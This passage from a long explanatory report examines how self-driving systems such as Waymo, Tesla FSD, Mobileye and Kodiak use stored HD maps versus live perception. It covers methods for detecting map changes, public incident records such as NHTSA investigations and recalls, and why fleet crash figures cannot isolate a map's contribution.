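That protection worsens the score by 1.9 points when the map is right and improves it by 6.2 when the map is wrong. It improves the average score only if the map is wrong more than about 23% of the time, and real maps are wrong far less often than that. A team that chooses its network by average score would therefore choose the unprotected one. To justify the protection, it would have to score the changed places separately, as Wild and colleagues do, or give more weight to dangerous errors.

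### Dates, reports and repairs

A stored map could also record when someone last confirmed each element. Nuro's network receives the position and type of each stored line, but not its date. If changes continued at Pittsburgh's rate, about 3% of squares would have changed after two years. With the 95% and 5% used above, one conflicting look would raise the probability that the map is wrong to about 39%. In Palo Alto after five months, the same look would raise it to about 1%. Nearby roadworks could justify a much higher starting probability, so a single cone might be enough reason to rely less on the stored lanes.

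Cars in a fleet can also report conflicts to each other. *HD Live Map Part 3*, a 2017 article from the digital-map company HERE, describes a rule for handling these reports. If one car reports a discrepancy and later cars do not, the system can usually discount it. If several cars report the same one, the system flags it for investigation. Reports from different cars on different days are much closer to independent observations than successive frames from one car. But cars that run the same software share its faults, so the same strip of tar may mislead all of them. A person who checks the images can catch that kind of error.

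Other methods update the map automatically. The survey *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) describes some that attach a confidence to the stored map or add and remove points as vehicles report new observations. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a system from Alibaba's logistics company CaiNiao, both detects outdated parts of the map and repairs them. The network in the car sorts map elements into confirmed, outdated and new. A server then merges the reports from several trips, giving more weight to the more certain ones. On straight roads the map scored 45.6 mAP on the second pass and 57.6 on the third, compared with 39.9 for MapTracker, which uses only the current drive. The test covered only 15 places, six of them straight roads.

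RTMap was weaker at detecting changes. It caught 48.9% of real crosswalk changes and correctly classified 66.0% of unchanged scenes, for an average of 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Du and colleagues suggest adding a component that detects occlusion, since a parked van can make a crosswalk seem to have disappeared.

Waymo said in 2020 that its cars compare their sensor data with the stored map. When a car finds a change, it can choose another route and alert the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time. These alerts mostly help later cars. The first car to arrive after a change has only its own sensors and a few seconds of memory to detect it, so it still needs a safe response to a map that may be wrong.

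### Maps with less in them

A smaller map has fewer elements that can be wrong. If each element is right 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, a junction with 100 stored elements has a 39% chance of at least one error, compared with 5% for a junction with ten. Real changes cluster, so the difference is smaller in practice, but a smaller map also takes less work to check and update.

The trucking company Kodiak makes this case for highways. Duvallet, in *Kodiak AI sparse maps*, says that its maps contain lane boundaries, road connections and attributes such as speed limits, and take up only kilobytes per mile. Ordinary trucks collect the data for updates, which the company sends out almost every day. When the sensor data doesn't match the map, the truck relies on the sensors and builds a temporary map until the two match again. Duvallet describes the design but gives no error rates,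 so this isn't evidence that it works better.

The argument is weaker for city streets. Duvallet concedes that HD maps work "pretty well for robotaxis", partly because a robotaxi can take another street while staff repair the map, whereas a long-haul truck often has no alternative to the highway. City driving also depends on details that a sparse map leaves out, such as a kerb behind a bus or a driveway between shops.

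When the stored map was missing, the score of Shon and colleagues' driveline network dropped far less than that of a network with a full HD map, but only because the driveline network's map had helped it less. Without a map, the two scored almost the same. The test removed the map completely, so it does not show how either network would respond to a map that was present but wrong.

A city car could keep speed limits and turn restrictions in its stored map, since they take up little space and cameras often cannot recover them once the sign is out of view. A kerb close to the car is usually visible, so the network could measure it live and use the stored line mainly when something blocks the view. This would reduce the harm when a stored kerb is out of date. The hardest case would still be a kerb that has moved and is also hidden, because the old line is then the only information the car has.

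## What deployed systems do, and how they have failed in cities

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives while the owner watches and takes over when it goes wrong. Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service. For years the two companies took opposite views of stored maps, but both have since changed their positions, Tesla more than Waymo.

### Waymo: a stored map and a live one

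Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the HD map as another input alongside the sensors, "acting as a mental memory". Waymo finds the map most helpful in poor visibility and on complicated streets. The map also lets the onboard computer focus on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

Waymo also uses the map to speed up validation, so that its cars can carry riders without a driver from the first trip in a new area. This use has little to do with memory. A map probably helps because engineers can list every junction in the service area in advance and test the software on each one in simulation, whereas a company without a map has to find the difficult junctions by driving through them.

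Waymo's model also draws HD maps, according to Waymo's 2025 account of its AI, so the car can have two versions of the same kerb. Waymo does not explain which version the car uses when they differ. Choosing between them is the hard part, given how often Nuro's network kept relying on an old map after a major change.

A separate program on the car checks each path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This protects against many planning errors, but perhaps not against errors in the map. If the checker takes speed limits or lane directions from the same stored map as the planner, one wrong entry affects both. Waymo has not said where the checker gets this information.

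### Tesla: back to building maps

Tesla initially wanted detailed maps. In 2015, according to Lambert, it told *Fortune* that it was using customers' cars to build maps with "100 times the level of granularity" of ordinary navigation. On an earnings call reported by Teslarati, chief executive Elon Musk said that full autonomy needed much higher-definition maps than existed anywhere, and that Tesla was making them.

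By 2019 Musk had reversed his position. 9to5Google quoted him calling high-precision maps a "really bad idea" that makes a system "extremely brittle". He said the car comes to depend on them and cannot adapt. Elluswamy's *CVPR'22 WAD Keynote* (2022) showed a Tesla driving through dense San Francisco streets using live video from eight cameras and no HD map.

Tesla kept using ordinary maps throughout. *Tesla veut se passer de Google Maps* (Aymeric, 2026) explains that Google supplies the base map, satellite images, places of interest and traffic data, while Tesla's own software computes the route. FSD's driving network receives the navigation map and the route as inputs. Not Tesla App's *Tesla fetches additional map data when you use the navigation system* reports that the cars also send the speed limits they detect to a map service every two minutes, or about every 1.3 km at 25 mph.

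In China, Tesla made a deal in 2024 to use lane-level maps from the internet company Baidu. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that nobody outside the companies knew how FSD would use them. One analyst it quoted thought Tesla was unlikely to start relying on HD maps, and another thought the point of the deal was Baidu's licence to collect mapping data.

Most recently, Ashok Elluswamy said on Tesla's earnings call of 21 October 2026 that the company was building an AI-based mapping and navigation system from what its cars collectively learn. He was answering a shareholder who had written that mapping was still a problem for FSD, especially for speed limits, parking and typical routes, and had asked why Tesla relied on other companies' maps. Elluswamy agreed that it shouldn't rely on them. IT之家's *特斯拉确认正自研AI地图，将随FSD v15逐步推送* (2026), a Chinese technology report, adds that the maps might mark potholes,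 driveways with blocked views and dangerous junctions, but this looks like its own guess.

Version 15 of FSD reached its first users in November. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that its navigation learns from the routes other Teslas take, for now only at the start and end of a trip. Navigation maps are weakest there, since they may not show which entrance to a car park is open. The car also uses the owner's parking history to choose a space. If the driver twice overrides its slowing for a particular speed camera, it remembers that. Because this preference is tied to one camera and kept between trips, it is a very small persistent map.

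Lambert argues that Tesla's cars now do the same job as Waymo's, and that the greater detail of Waymo's maps makes no difference. He has a point, since both companies now accept that a car needs facts about a place that its sensors cannot reliably supply. But the level of detail matters to Musk's argument. A car that steers by a stored kerb can hit the real one if the kerb has moved. A car with a wrong speed limit in its map drives too fast or too slowly, which may be dangerous, but it still finds the kerb with its cameras. Musk's objection therefore applies much more to maps that a car steers by than to maps that supply facts such as speed limits. It also applies much more to a car that obeys its map than to one that can overrule it.

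### Mobileye: lane-level maps from ordinary cars

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance cameras and chips to many carmakers, has for years built maps from data sent by cars fitted with its cameras. The cars detect lane markings, signs and the paths that drivers take, and upload a short description instead of video. Mobileye puts the size of this description at about 10 kilobytes per kilometre. Its servers merge the descriptions from many drives over the same road into one lane-level map.

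This gives far wider coverage than survey cars can, and frequent updates where traffic is heavy. But the map can only contain what the cameras and their software detected. If a row of parked vans hides a kerb from every passing car, the kerb will be missing from the map however many cars pass. A person working from a survey can at least notice the gap and send a car back.

### Red lights at one junction in Maryland

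The most detailed public record of FSD's failures in cities is an investigation concerning traffic signals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened it in October 2025 in response to owners' complaints, crash reports and press reports. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimated that it covered 2.88 million Teslas. Carrier Management (2025) put the initial total at 58 reports, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December there were 80 reports, including 62 complaints from drivers, according to EVMagz.

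In six of the crash reports, a Tesla with FSD switched on drove into a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes injured people. Captive International's *Red light for Tesla as US regulators start autonomous vehicle investigation*, citing the file, adds that in at least some cases the car seems to have stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. It also reports that several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA says Tesla has since "taken action".

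The record establishes nothing more and does not give a cause. A car waiting at a red light needs to know which signal applies to its lane and what colour that signal is now. The colour is visible, and neither a longer memory nor a map would supply it. Which signal applies is often harder to work out, for example where a turn lane has its own arrow beside the lights for through traffic. An HD map can store which signal applies to each lane. A map would probably have helped if the Joppa cars reacted to a green meant for another lane, but not if they misread the colour.

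InsideEVs quotes NHTSA's description of 19 instances in which a car didn't stay stopped, didn't stop fully, or failed to "detect and display the correct traffic signal state". The last group is weaker evidence of a perception failure than it seems. A wrong icon on the screen doesn't prove that the planner was wrong about the light, because the icon and the decision to drive may come from different outputs of the network.

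The repetition is more informative. If the 19 reports had fallen at random on even 10,000 equally busy junctions, the chance that any two shared a junction would be under 2%. So something about the Joppa junction, such as the position of its signals, probably caused trouble repeatedly. Some of the repeat reports might instead have come from one commuter who uses the junction every day.

NHTSA does not say how Tesla remedied the problem at a single junction. Tesla could have added a fact about the junction to a stored map, changed the network's weights by retraining it on recordings from there, or asked the road authority to adjust something.

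In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA sets out to assess how FSD detects and responds to signs and lane markings as well as traffic signals. A memory or map failure is more likely with lane markings, because other cars often cover them.

### People and signals hidden from the car

The clearest failure of object permanence in a city involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

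Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and that it was designed to move out of traffic after one. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not track them.

A longer memory probably would not have helped here, and neither would a map. A person who was in front of the car a second ago and has not come out on either side is probably under it, and a memory of a few seconds is long enough to conclude that. Better tracking might not have prevented the dragging, because the car misclassified the impact and might have driven to the kerb anyway.

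Elluswamy's 2022 keynote describes a milder example from Tesla's own testing, in which a pickup truck looked like a fence. The network for moving objects identified the truck correctly while it was moving, but stopped detecting it after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. The network had relied on the truck's motion to identify it, and by then that motion was too far in the past for the network to use. Tesla responded by training another network instead of lengthening the memory. The new network marks which parts of the space around the car are occupied, whatever occupies them, so the planner avoids the truck even if the software mistakes it for a fence.

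That solves part of the problem. A planner that treats the truck as a fence won't hit it, but it also won't predict that the truck will drive off when the light changes.

The same network estimates which parts of the scene the car cannot see and what blocks them. If a tree hides the cross street, the car creeps forward until it has a view. This lets the car deal with something hidden that has never been in view, without memory or a map, and it works at junctions, where the car can wait.

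In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from there. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo later recalled its software because of how it behaved around school buses.

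If that account is right, the car could not see the school bus's lights. A memory would have helped only if the car had seen them earlier, and a map of school bus stops would have slightly improved its odds of responding correctly. The simplest remedy is to train the network to treat a stopped school bus's lights as on when it cannot see them, which requires neither a memory nor a map.

### A pole without a kerb

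Waymo's first such case with a documented map fault was in May 2024. An empty car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley to pick up a passenger when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. The pole stood at road level, with no kerb between it and the driving surface.

Waymo recalled the software in all 672 of its driverless cars the following month. According to its report to NHTSA, the software had given the pole a low damage score, meaning it predicted that a collision would do little harm. The report also says the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable part of the alley. Waymo corrected the scoring and added the edge to the map.

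This case requires less inference because, according to the record, the map was part of the cause. The car had evidently detected something, since software cannot score an object it has not detected. The failure required both the missing road edge on the map and the wrong score, because correcting either would have given the planner a reason to avoid the pole.

Correcting the score protects the car at every pole in every city, but adding the edge protects it only in one alley unless Waymo also searched its other maps for the same gap. An explicit map makes that search possible.

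The case counts against any simple argument for or against maps. A car with a detailed map still hit a large fixed object, partly because a line was missing from the map, but a car with no map would have had only the faulty score to rely on.

### Wrong speed limits and missed exits

Tesla's most common map-related failures seem to be less dramatic. In 2026 Teslarati, a news site that mostly favours the company, called navigation the "glaring Achilles' heel" of FSD. It listed owners' reports of wrong turns, missed exits, speed limits that do not exist and arrivals at the back entrance of a building. It also reported that drivers often have to take over more for navigation than for the driving itself, and that Tesla had begun surveying owners about navigation.

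These reports come from owners and don't measure how often the problem occurs, but Elluswamy conceded the shareholder's point in October, so Tesla accepts that the problem exists. It is harder to tell which of the car's stores of information is at fault, because different errors lead to the same complaint. A car that suddenly slows to 25 mph on a 45 mph road may have used an old entry in the navigation map, misread a sign meant for a side street, or passed a correct sign so long ago that it is no longer in the car's short-term memory.

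Tesla chose a better map as its remedy, which suggests that it blames the stored data or at least finds them easiest to improve. Fleet data should work well for speed limits, since fifty cars on different days will rarely all misread the same sign.

Learning routes from other drivers is riskier, because drivers sometimes break the rules. If most Teslas leave a shopping centre by cutting through the petrol station next door, a system that copies routes will learn to do the same. Tesla would have to combine the recorded routes with stored information about what is legal.

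Version 15 is also supposed to choose more appropriate speeds in school zones, according to Nedelea. Tesla has not said whether the car locates the zones from a map or from the signs.

### Closed and flooded roads

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they had entered a construction zone closed to traffic. Such closures are among the hardest things to keep current in a stored map, because they may begin at ten in the evening and end at five in the morning. Until somebody reports the closure, the map shows an open road, and the car must rely on cones, barriers and signs.

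The entry alone does not show why the car went in. It may have failed to detect the barriers, or it may have detected them and seen an apparent way through. A stored map could have contributed by making the lanes behind the barrier look like valid places to drive, as Nuro's old maps did with rebuilt junctions, but this is only a reasonable suspicion. A car without an HD map would also have had a route through the closure, since the navigation map would not have shown the closure either.

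Waymo's alerts to the rest of the fleet should at least protect the cars that arrive later. When several cars make the same mistake at the same closure, the first car may not have reported it, or its report may not have reached the others.

Waymo has also had to issue a recall over flooded roads. Water hides the road surface, so a camera or lidar may register a flat, empty road with no sign of how deep the water is. A stored map can help more here than at a construction site, because the road under the water has not changed shape. If the map includes the height of the road surface and the car can find the edge of the water, the software can calculate the depth at the lowest point by subtracting the road's height there from its height at the water's edge. Neither the recall nor the cars' behaviour shows whether Waymo's software could do this.

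Tesla says version 15 should avoid deep standing water. The software would have to judge the depth from camera images, unless Tesla adds road heights to its new maps.

### Why fleet figures cannot isolate the map

Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. Tesla says that version 15 needs 25 times fewer critical interventions than before, but as Nedelea points out, it does not publish the rate it started from. Neither figure shows what a map contributes, and dividing one company's numbers by the other's would not show it either, because the two systems differ in much more than maps. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, gives the distances for Tesla in this table:

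| | Waymo robotaxis | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla FSD in nine EU countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras | Cameras |
| Person responsible for taking over | None in the car | None in the car | Driver |
| Stored map | HD map | Navigation map, own maps in development | Navigation map, own maps in development |
| Where it drives | Mapped service areas | Limited service areas | Wherever the owner goes |
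| Distance reported | Over 320 million km | Nearly 3.2 million km | Over 160 million km |

Supervision distorts the comparison most. Suppose a supervised car's software would run a red light once every 10,000 miles, but the driver prevents 99 of every 100 of these errors. The car then runs one red light per million miles. A driverless car that runs one every 500,000 miles has twice that rate, although its software makes the error one-fiftieth as often.

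The public record can also miss the driver's corrections, because a driver who brakes in time has no crash to report and may not file a complaint. We therefore can't calculate a failure rate from the 80 reports in NHTSA's file. Waymo's cars also get human help that the public doesn't see, since they can request advice from remote staff when the software has trouble interpreting a scene.

Comparing only the driverless services removes the effect of a human driver but leaves too little data, because Tesla's total is only 3.2 million km (about 2 million miles). If human drivers had one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, a fleet as safe as they are would have an average of 0.4 such crashes over that distance, and none about 67% of the time. A fleet ten times safer would average 0.04 and have none about 96% of the time, so a clean record would hardly distinguish the two. Over Waymo's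 200 million miles, the averages would be 40 and 4.

Waymo has driven enough miles, but the comparison with human drivers covers its whole system, including the lidar and the choice of streets, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the maps. Waymo also drives only where it has a map, so it has no driverless record from unmapped streets for comparison.

To measure the map's effect on driving, a company would have to run the same software with the same sensors on the same streets, with and without the map. It would also need a version trained without a map, because the performance of a network trained with one can collapse when the map is removed, as the Uni-PrevPredMap comparison showed. Waymo could do much of this in its simulator without risk to riders. Neither company has published such a test.

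### Cost and speed of expansion

Each company's map policy fits its business. Waymo owns its cars and chooses where they go, so it can map a city once and use the map on every trip. Tesla's customers drive anywhere, and Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026.

Suppose surveying and annotating a kilometre of street costs $5,000, an invented but plausible price. Mapping a city with 2,000 km of streets would then cost $10 million. If 1,000 taxis each drove 200 km a day there, they would cover 73 million km a year, and the map would cost 14 cents per kilometre driven in the first year, or less than 3 cents if spread over five years. Mapping all of the roughly 6.7 million km of public roads in the United States at the same price would cost about $33 billion, or roughly $19,000 for each of Tesla's subscriptions worldwide.

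The map also has to stay correct. At the rate Lambert and Hays found in Washington, about two squares of the same city's map would change each day. A small team could check that many, but the map would have to rely on the fleet's own reports for temporary closures.

The argument that HD maps cost too much was strong for private cars but weak for taxis in dense cities. It is getting weaker for both because more of the mapping is now automated. Waymo says that an AI-driven system keeps its maps up to date, and Mobileye's and Tesla's customers collect survey data for free during ordinary driving.

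Tesla has expanded quickly with a human in the driver's seat. It offers FSD in nine EU countries, where more than 100,000 people use it, and nobody had to survey those roads first. Aymeric notes that France still forbids it, so the speed of expansion also depends on regulators.

By the end of September 2026, Tesla had driven about one hundredth as far as Waymo without a human in the seat, though its total had grown eightfold in a quarter. Tesla's driverless service is still smaller than Waymo's, even though it does not rely on HD maps. Both companies still have to show, city by city, that their cars can cope with nobody ready to take over, and Waymo claims that its maps shorten that work. It has not published how long it takes to map a new city, or how long validation would take without the map.
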